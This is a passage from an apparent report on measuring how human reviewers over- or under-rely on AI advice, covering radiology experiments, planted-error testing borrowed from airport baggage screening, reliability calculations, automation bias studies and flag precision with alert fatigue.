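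A radiologist can also misjudge how much of the AI's evidence is new. Both have looked at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already used some of the information behind the AI's probability. Under Bayes' rule, the radiologist should count only what the AI adds to their own judgment. A radiologist who treats the two as independent instead gives the AI's probability the full weight it would have for someone who knew only how common the finding is. The paper's general term for this error is signal dependence neglect. When the radiologist and the AI tend to be right and wrong together, the term is correlation neglect.

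The researchers could not observe which version a radiologist was using, so they calculated both for every reading and tested which one better predicted the probabilities radiologists gave when they could see the AI's output. Calculating the independent version requires only the AI's probability and the frequency of the finding. For the Bayesian version, they trained a machine-learning model to predict the reference answer from both the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones, then subtracted the radiologist's own log-odds. Random variation in each unaided reading would distort the weights, so they corrected for it using other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray.

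The independent version fitted much better, with a misfit statistic of 3, against 29 and 32 for two versions that allowed for the overlap. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own judgment. The radiologists therefore seem to have both given the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had already seen.

### Why double counting causes over-reaction

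An invented example shows how the two mistakes differ. Suppose 15 percent of patients have a finding. In one case, the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities are both 70 percent, largely because of the same shadow on the X-ray. The finding is present in 75 percent of such cases. In another case, the radiologist's probability is 40 percent and the AI's is 30 percent. The finding is present in 35 percent of cases like that one.

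| How the radiologist combines the two | Radiologist 70%, AI 70% | Radiologist 40%, AI 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 75% | 35% |
| Half weight on what the AI adds | 73% | 37% |
| Full weight, treating the AI as independent | 97% | 62% |
| Estimated weights (0.26 and 0.88), treating the AI as independent | 80% | 47% |

Underweighting alone moves the radiologist's estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI still helps a little. Treating the AI as independent can do harm. In the 70/70 case, the radiologist counts the same shadow twice and becomes far too confident. In the 40/30 case, the radiologist raises the estimate because the AI's 30 percent is twice the usual frequency of the finding, which on its own is evidence that the finding is present. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI's lower figure should have brought the estimate down.

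The example also shows that underweighting can limit the damage from double counting. If these radiologists gave the AI full weight but still treated it as independent, their answers would be further from the truth in both cases. So a low weight on the AI is not enough reason to tell reviewers to rely on it more.

The experiment directly tests whether underweighting was the only problem. In 22.5 percent of readings, the AI's evidence pointed one way if treated as independent and the other way if the radiologist allowed for the overlap. In these readings, the average distance from the reference answer rose by 0.042 when radiologists could see the AI's output. In another 25.1 percent, the evidence pointed the same way under both treatments and was no stronger when treated as independent, so double counting could not cause an over-reaction. The distance fell by 0.095 in this group. If underweighting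 were the only problem, the distance would have fallen in both groups.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a purely theoretical model to work out when double counting outweighs the benefit of an AI's advice. This depends mainly on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap still does better with the AI if the overlap is below one half, but does worse with a weak AI if it is above one half. For example, suppose a marker ignores an overlap of three-quarters, has no prior expectation about the score, and makes errors with a standard deviation of 10 marks. The AI then helps only if its own errors have a standard deviation below about 14 marks.

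In the essay example, a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an overlap of one-fifth. A marker who ignored the overlap would give the AI's score a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.94. That marker would still do far better than without the AI, but slightly worse than by copying its score (an error of 5.14 marks rather than 5.00). Ignoring the overlap can therefore lead a reviewer who averages two scores to give too little weight to the better source, whereas a reviewer who combines probabilities would see the evidence as stronger than it is.

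### How firm the estimates are

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for the size of the underweighting. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 were calculated as if the radiologists' unaided probabilities were accurate, but a radiologist who says "90 percent" may be right only 75 percent of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues first adjusted those probabilities to match how often the findings were actually present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The independent version still fitted best, but the two weights were now almost equal, and automation neglect is defined by the gap between them. Much of the apparent neglect may therefore come from how radiologists express their confidence. The researchers also had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

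Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the same experiment and found another sign that confidence matters. He measured yes-or-no accuracy on 15 findings, which rose from 90.09 percent without the AI to 90.61 percent with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. When he analyzed the three groups separately, however, the link with confidence was statistically significant only among the 35 radiologists who always read a case without the AI first, so a second look at the X-ray may have contributed.

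The choice of reference answers affects the benchmark too. The AI outperformed 78 percent of radiologists when the five specialists supplied the reference, but only 43 percent when the reference was the average opinion of the other participants, who had the clinical history but not the AI. The second reference may favor the participants, since it comes from people like them. Still, a less accurate AI deserves less weight, so the choice of reference affects how much weight counts as too little.

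#### What the radiologists knew about the AI

Ignorance of the AI's accuracy does not obviously explain the results. Before starting, the radiologists saw how the AI had performed on various findings and read that it had done about as well as experts in earlier research. They also looked at 50 example X-rays with its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. They knew the AI used only the X-ray. In a survey at the end, 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate and 13 percent thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

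To learn how much of the AI's evidence they have already used, a radiologist would need to see how often the AI was right when it disagreed with them, and on what kinds of cases. They cannot work this out from average accuracy figures.

#### Whether higher stakes would change the result

No patient's care depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have put in less effort than they would at work. But they were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who originally read the X-rays.

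The researchers also offered some randomly chosen radiologists a chance to win a $120 gift card based on their accuracy. Seeing the AI's output narrowed the gap between the radiologist's probability and the AI's by 0.033 without this incentive and 0.054 with it. The incentive may therefore have led radiologists to follow the AI more closely, but the AI's effect on accuracy hardly differed between the two groups.

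A gift card does not motivate reviewers the way the risk of a lawsuit or of harm to a patient does. The pulmonary embolism data that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected come from real practice but do not include the unaided judgments needed to estimate the weights.

#### Other tasks and newer models

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also found that people responded too little to an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the probability that GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024, gave of each being true. When that probability was close to 0 or 100 percent, they would have been right more often by following it.

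The cause was different, though. The fact-checkers gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to their own judgment. In the radiology model, this means *d* was too high, whereas for the radiologists *b* was too low. Both patterns produce a low weight of advice, so weight of advice alone cannot distinguish them. One possible reason for the difference is that the fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and could learn how reliable the AI was. Their judgments were also only weakly correlated with the AI's among true statements (0.13) and among false ones (0.20), so there was less shared evidence to count twice.

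People don't always resist an AI's answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates that knew much more than they did. People alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, a randomly chosen AI got a little over half, and the teams got 81.7 percent. Only 7.7 percent of the final answers differed from both available AI responses. This figure doesn't measure how much weight people gave those responses, since some may have agreed with an AI from the start, but it gives little sign that they neglected them.

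None of these experiments measures how much weight people give to the newest models. CheXpert dates from 2019. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky projected their fact-checking results to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, and estimated that the best division of work between people and the AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. But they assumed people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o.

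A marking team should recalculate the best weight whenever its AI changes. If an update cut the standard deviation of the AI's errors from 5 marks to 3, the best weight in the essay example with independent errors would rise from 0.8 to 0.92. A marker who kept using 0.8, which was right before the update, would then be giving the AI too little weight.

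## Testing reviewers with deliberately wrong recommendations

Because a good AI makes few mistakes, an organizer who wants to measure over-reliance may need to plant some. The organizer chooses how many of these seeded errors to include and knows the right answer in each case in advance.

### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports have tested security staff this way for more than 20 years. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image, so the test does not decide what happens to the real bag. The main score is the hit rate, the share of inserted items that the screener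 reports. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million tests in which an image of a prohibited item was inserted into an X-ray scan. The 728 screeners worked at a European airport and took the tests over four years. The study also covered nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on the inserted images predicted how well they did in the covert tests. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how people handle real ones, although an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest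 correlation in one set of data and none in another.

### Choosing the errors

The best seeded errors are mistakes that the AI has actually made. Reversing correct recommendations takes less work, but it makes the test too easy because the AI's real mistakes tend to fall on answers that people also find hard. In the 1,000-answer example, Reviewer C accepted 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes. C's initial judgment was wrong on 30 of those 100 answers, but on only 120 of the 900 that the AI got right. Suppose the organizer reversed a random sample of the 900 correct recommendations, and C treated them like real mistakes, accepting all those that matched C's initial judgment and one in seven of the rest. C would then accept only about 26 percent of them and would look much more careful than C is.

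Airport screening has the same difficulty. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images, the screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic. In some, the inserted object seemed to pass through another item. In others, the weapon was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, such as on top of a small purse. The researchers concluded that hit rates probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. In grading, a score of 2 out of 10 on a nearly perfect essay would be just as easy to spot.

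To collect real AI mistakes, two people can grade several hundred answers from the current exam before the main marking begins, without seeing the AI's output. If the AI is wrong on 10 percent of answers, 300 answers will yield about 30 mistakes. Each can go into the queue with the AI's original score, confidence figure and comments. Answers from last year's exam are less suitable, since the questions have usually changed and reviewers would notice.

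The planted errors should also vary in direction and size. If they are all wrong passes, a severe marker who overrides passes by habit will look vigilant. If they are all off by five marks, the test won't show whether reviewers catch the one-mark errors that decide a borderline grade. Evaluators should break down the results by direction and size, as with override rates.

### Including right recommendations

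A test also needs correct recommendations with known answers, because without them false alarms can't be counted and a reviewer who overrides everything will look perfect. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, encountered this problem in cabin baggage screening. Some screeners almost never raised an alarm on a bag without a test image, while others did so on up to 19 percent of such bags. The software could not distinguish a false alarm from the discovery of a real knife, so a screener might have had a high hit rate only because they raised many alarms.

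Checked luggage allowed a better test. The people who screen it work away from the passengers, so the software could show them complete images of stored bags. Each bag with a bomb also existed in a version without one, and half of the test images showed harmless bags, so the researchers could count false alarms as well as hits.

Someone organizing grading tests can copy this design by preparing two versions of each answer, one with a wrong recommendation and one with a right one, and randomly choosing which version each reviewer gets. A third version with no recommendation is worth adding for comparison.

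### Running the test without affecting real grades

Reviewers should know that tests occur but not which items are tests. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the system was monitoring them. Announcing the tests may make reviewers a little more careful, but unannounced tests are hard to keep secret, and reviewers who discover them may stop trusting the organizer. The list of test items belongs in a part of the log that reviewers can't open. Since reviewers talk to each other, it helps to plant the items at different times for different people.

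A planted score must never become a student's grade. If the test answers come from an early round of blind grading, each already has an official result, and the system can discard the reviewer's decision. If the organizer plants an error on an ungraded answer, another reviewer has to grade it afterwards with the AI's real recommendation. Planted items also need to stay out of the AI's training data and accuracy figures, and out of reviewers' ordinary override rates.

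### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 30 planted errors out of 30 may still miss about one in ten. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* errors is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. For 30 errors, this chance falls to 5 percent when *m* is 9.5 percent, so a perfect score rules out only miss rates above that. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests, which gives 10 percent here.

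A reviewer who misses 12 of 30 deliberately wrong recommendations has an observed miss rate of 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 25 to 58 percent. The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more tests.

| Planted errors | Highest plausible miss rate if the reviewer misses none | 95% interval if the reviewer misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 17% to 69% |
| 30 | 10% | 25% to 58% |
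| 100 | 3% | 31% to 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 35% to 46% |

Comparing two reviewers takes many planted errors. If one reviewer misses 20 percent of errors and the other misses 40 percent, each must be tested on about 80 planted errors for an 80 percent chance that the difference will be statistically significant.

### When to judge a team and when a person

Thirty planted errors per reviewer are enough to assess a team. If 20 reviewers face 30 errors each and miss 40 percent of the 600, the margin of error is about 4 points. This assumes that the errors differ from reviewer to reviewer. If all 20 see the same 30 errors, the result will depend heavily on how hard those errors are to catch. But using the same errors for everyone makes it fairer to compare reviewers, so an organizer who wants to assess the team and also compare its members can give everyone a common set of errors and add others that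 differ by reviewer.

Judging an individual reviewer requires many more planted errors. Suppose a department gives each reviewer ten planted errors and retrains anyone who misses more than 30 percent of them. A reviewer whose true miss rate is 20 percent has a 12 percent chance of failing, and one whose true miss rate is 40 percent has a 38 percent chance of passing. With 100 planted errors per reviewer, those chances fall to under 1 percent and about 2 percent.

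Test designers describe this kind of precision as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. Buser and colleagues cite a common guideline that reliability should be at least 0.7 for assessing groups or getting a first indication about individuals. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, it should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. They found that a screener needed about 100 test images to reach 0.7. Their data also followed the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability *r*₂ of a test that is *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*₁:

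*r*₂ = *k r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

By this formula, 30 images would give a reliability of only 0.41. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, and 0.9 nearly 390. A marker who reviews 200 answers a month, 3 percent of them planted, would need more than two years to see 170, and the AI would probably have changed by then. For most grading teams, a poor score on planted errors therefore justifies a closer look at a reviewer's work or a longer test, but not a penalty. Extreme results are an exception. If a reviewer misses 27 of 30 errors, the confidence interval for their miss rate is 74 to 97 percent, far above any reasonable limit.

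Reliability also depends on how much reviewers differ and how hard the test is, so the figures for baggage screening are only a rough guide to grading. When nearly everyone catches nearly everything, the small differences between reviewers are mostly luck. Hofer and Schwaninger found this among 333 cabin-baggage screeners with very high hit rates, whose scores on even and odd days had a correlation of only 0.33 despite seven months of data. For 74 screeners of checked luggage, whose test images were harder and more carefully prepared, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. A grading team can run the same check by splitting each reviewer's tests into two halves and correlating the scores.

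### Greek teachers and the wrong mark of 5 out of 10

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest experiment with planted grading errors. It tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark less often when they think it comes from an AI. The researchers recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece and showed each of them one student exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague, and told the others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

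They also randomly varied the student's work. The exercise had five parts, and a list beside it showed which were correct. With four correct parts, the fair mark was 8, so the suggested 5 was too harsh. With one correct part, the fair mark was 2, so the same 5 was too lenient. Because they changed the work instead of the suggested mark, all the teachers saw the same suggestion.

The outcome was how far the teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 was 3 marks off in either case.

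| Suggested 5 was | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Difference in averages | Regression estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22 percent larger when the mark was too harsh. That figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the teacher's county, subject, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 14 percent. Random assignment makes the groups comparable apart from chance, so adjustment should mostly make an estimate more precise, but here it also increased the estimated effect by about half. The gap is larger with the AI label under both methods, but its size depends enough on the method that anyone quoting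 the 22 percent should give the 14 percent too.

For lenient marks, the researchers detected no difference between the labels. The interval is so wide that it includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone does not show that teachers treated the two sources alike. A combined analysis of both scenarios provides better evidence that direction matters, because it found that the label's effect was significantly larger for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

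#### The label's effect and the pull of any suggested mark

The AI label explains only a small part of the gap between teachers' marks and the fair mark of 8. When teachers thought the harsh mark came from a colleague, their marks were still 1.38 away from the fair one on average, and the AI label added 0.2 or 0.3 to that. Much of the 1.38 may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Some may also reflect teachers' own views about what the work deserved. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every teacher saw a suggested mark. A group that graded the same work with no suggestion would have shown how far teachers' own marks were from 8.

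Although the headline result is about harsh marks, the gaps were larger for lenient marks under both labels. When the label said "colleague", teachers removed more than half of the error if the fair mark was 8, but only about a third if it was 2. They may simply have been reluctant to give a student a 2.

In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent whichever source physicians believed it came from. An organization that plants wrong AI scores and sees reviewers accept them has measured over-reliance, but it hasn't shown that reviewers defer to the AI because it is an AI. To find out, it would need to present some of the wrong scores as a colleague's.

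#### Who was most affected, and why

The label's effect on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was small and not significant among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident in their technological skills. But some of the confidence intervals overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups.

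Their explanation for the effect is less well supported than the effect itself. They attribute about 73 percent of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was more able than a colleague, based on ratings teachers gave after entering their marks. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

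The list of correct and incorrect parts made the error unusually easy to see. A marker who has to find the student's mistakes without that list might rely on the AI more, or might read the answer more closely. Each teacher marked only one exercise, so the experiment measures the teachers as a group and can't identify which of them over-relied.

### Wrong advice to radiologists and physicians

Medical experiments have found much larger effects. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose the suggested categories, but the radiologists thought they came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes in the table come from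 *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of these cases wrong. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it more than the other groups did.

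The falls of 37 to 60 points don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions caused, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion. Nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged anyway, and right suggestions may also have raised the scores in the other column. Sánchez describes a smaller experiment by Taib and colleagues (2026) that included unaided readings. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without an AI's prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. That 32-point difference is a more direct estimate of the AI's influence, though it comes from only ten readers.

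#### The 2025 trial of AI-trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had put errors for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but a trained doctor should be able to identify them.

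Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with unchanged recommendations and 73.3 percent with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was 90.5 percent in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If so, the drop on the three cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

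The trial shows that physicians with this training still follow wrong advice, even when they can choose whether to look at it. It does not show that the training failed. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. It also had no group without AI. The physicians who received unchanged recommendations had good advice on all six cases, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the loss of that help rather than harm from the errors. A physician who recognized a flawed recommendation and ignored it would still have had to find the diagnosis alone.

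The size of the main result also depends on the scoring. An earlier registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), gave the best first-choice diagnosis 2 points, no more than a single well-chosen supporting finding. The later registration gave the diagnosis 18 points and a supporting finding 1 point. The heavier weight is reasonable because the first choice usually determines a patient's treatment, but it ties the reasoning score closely to the one decision that the planted errors targeted. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), again planted errors in three of six cases, this time to test a warning signal.

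### Whether high planted error rates exaggerate over-reliance

Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the suggestions in their main set wrong, and half the suggestions in the physician trial were deliberately wrong. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30 percent of an AI's mammogram categories by one step without telling the six readers. The readers followed the wrong advice in 36.1 percent of cases when they saw it first, and in 33.9 percent when they saw it after making their own assessment. Deployed systems are wrong far less often than the AI advice in these experiments. Sánchez concludes that such experiments show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in everyday practice.

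That is right, but it doesn't settle whether everyday over-reliance is smaller or larger. The total damage is certainly smaller. If reviewers accept 40 percent of wrong recommendations, an AI that is wrong 30 percent of the time leaves errors in 12 percent of final decisions, and one that is wrong 2 percent of the time leaves them in 0.8 percent. But reviewers could well accept a larger share of the wrong recommendations, because people who rarely encounter errors tend to stop looking for them. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite several experiments in which people missed rare targets more often than common ones. Airports insert test images partly to keep threats from becoming too rare.

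Signal detection theory gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Take a reviewer with the same sensitivity as C (a *d′* of 1.95) who always sets the criterion to get as many final decisions right as possible, treating both kinds of mistake as equally serious:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Share of wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| 30% | 29% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 5% | 70% |
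| 2% | 85% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. When errors are rare, most doubts are unfounded, so a reviewer should override only when the evidence is overwhelming. Real reviewers don't adjust this precisely. At an error rate of 10 percent, C accepted 40 percent, not 56. But a team that plants errors in 30 percent of its test items could seriously underestimate how many errors its reviewers miss in daily work. Even a modest planting rate has some effect. If an AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, planting errors in another 3 percent of items more than doubles the number reviewers encounter.

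Other features of these experiments raise the estimate. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system just before it started to fail. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so participants may have checked less carefully than they would at work. The effect of simulating the AI is harder to predict. The radiologists had never used the supposed product, whereas someone who has used a real system for a year may have learned where it fails or got out of the habit of checking it.

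A team can check how realistic its test is by comparing how often reviewers miss planted errors and natural ones. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 real answers in a term and override the AI on 300. The team regrades all 300 and finds that 80 of the overrides corrected an AI mistake. It then blindly regrades 1,000 of the 9,700 accepted recommendations and finds 12 wrong, which suggests about 116 in total. The reviewers therefore missed about 116 of 196 natural errors, or 59 percent (95 percent interval roughly 43 to 72 percent). If the same reviewers missed only 35 percent of the planted errors, then the planted errors were too easy or too frequent.

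## Measuring responses to flags

A flag directs the reviewer's attention to an item but, unlike a recommended score, doesn't propose an answer. If the AI flags a chemistry answer for possible copying, the marker should compare it with other scripts. A marker who does this carefully may still leave the grade unchanged, so the final grade doesn't show whether the marker looked into the flag.

Reviewers also draw conclusions from the absence of a flag, because they can easily assume that the system has checked an unflagged answer. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested this with 120 medical students, who prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. Students missed the danger in 49.1 percent of cases when the system gave no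 alerts at all, and in 8.3 percent when its alerts were correct. When the system gave alerts but none for the dangerous medicine, they missed it in 77.8 percent. The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the built-in drug reference.

In those last cases, the system also raised a false alert about a safe medicine, which may have distracted some students from the dangerous one. Students left out the safe medicine in 64.3 percent of these cases, compared with 7.4 percent when there were no alerts. A faulty flagging system can therefore cause both errors of omission and errors of commission in the same case.

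### What to record for each flag

In the measures below, a flag is real if it points to a problem that should change the grade or lead to a further step, such as a plagiarism inquiry. A reviewer acts on a flag by making that change or taking that step.

| Measure | Calculation | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Share opened | Flags opened / flags shown | Treating an opened flag as one that the reviewer read |
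| Time to response | Time from the flag's appearance to the decision | Ignoring that flagged items are often harder |
| Share acted on | Flags followed by a lasting change or further step / flags shown | Counting changes that the reviewer later undoes |
| Share dismissed with a reason | Dismissals with a usable reason / all dismissals | Counting meaningless entries as reasons |
| Errors among unflagged items | Problems found / unflagged items audited | Auditing only items that someone complained about |

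The acceptance rate for flags should count only flags that reviewers saw. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI system at 12 German screening sites. The system generated a "safety net" alert for 3,959 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, but displayed it only if a radiologist using the software had first judged the scan unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, or 48 percent. Dividing by all the alerts generated would give 27 percent, which doesn't measure how radiologists responded because it includes alerts they never saw.

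Response times in the same study are hard to interpret. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds on scans with a safety-net alert. The tags may have influenced how closely they looked, but scans tagged as normal are also easier to read. Hiding the tags on a random share of scans would separate the two explanations. The share of flags opened is also a limited measure, as the example of the radiologists who hovered over AI alerts shows.

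A log can also miscount the flags that reviewers acted on. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department. In prescribing studies, an override means going ahead with an order despite an alert, which is equivalent to dismissing a flag. The hospital's log showed 200 overrides, but the patients' records showed 355. Many physicians had cancelled an order after the alert, then re-entered it within 48 hours. So at least 155 of the 182 alerts that had seemed to change an order made no lasting difference.

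The share of flags that users act on also depends on what the system requires of them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. The share of prescriptions stopped was 1 percent when the flag was only a reminder, 54 percent when physicians had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 97 percent when they had to revise it. The three types of flag covered different problems, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference. A 97 percent response to a compulsory flag is also weak evidence that physicians agreed with it.

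Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee a useful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Physicians chose "no overridden reason selected" for 38 percent of the overrides and "physician approved override," which doesn't explain why, for another 43 percent. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed themselves, 68 percent were nonsense such as "CCCC." A grading team should count only reasons that a second person could check, such as "the matching sentence comes from the question."

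### Flag precision and base rates

Flag precision is the share of flags that identify real problems. Suppose 1,000 answers include 20 with real problems, and the AI flags 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the 980 sound answers. It raises 18 + 98 = 116 flags, of which 18, or 15.5 percent, are correct. A perfect reviewer would dismiss the other 98, or 84.5 percent, so a manager who saw only the dismissal rate might well conclude that the reviewer was careless.

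In general, if π is the share of items with a problem, *s* the share of those items that the AI flags, and *f* the share of sound items that it flags, then:

flag precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

The base rate is the share of items that have a problem. When it is low, even a small error rate on the many sound items produces more false flags than real ones. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a flag by the AI's accuracy and ignore the base rate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes an extreme case, a large computer-security operation in which only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

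Two medical systems show how much the base rate matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used 31,951 hospital stays to test software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 213 prescriptions for errors.

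| | Items with a problem | Problems flagged | Sound items flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 90% | 10% | 15.5% |
| Sepsis warnings (Tuttle and colleagues) | 3.3% | 62% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| Prescription checks (Liu and colleagues) | 29.1% | 100% | 9.9% | 80.5% |

The prescription checker flagged sound items about as often as the AI in the invented example, but the checker's precision was five times as high, mostly because prescribing errors were so common. A grading team should therefore expect precision to change both when an exam produces fewer problems and when the team changes the flag threshold.

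Precision also depends on what counts as one flag. The sepsis software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, but the 14.5 percent figure uses only one score per hospital stay. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, precision was about 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every real one. The hourly figure is closer to what a clinician would experience, because each alert is a separate interruption. Similarly, an essay flagged for length, copying and poor handwriting gives the marker three flags to check.

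### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many irrelevant alerts that they start dismissing all alerts, including real ones, without careful thought. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* defines it by both a rise in overrides and a shift from deliberate to quick, habitual judgment.

A high override rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. Better evidence would be that reviewers dismiss more real flags as the total number of flags rises. A team could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to queues with many or few false flags, then comparing how often they act on the real ones.

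Much of the existing evidence is weaker than that. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and had higher override rates than those who received fewer than 10. But nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time.

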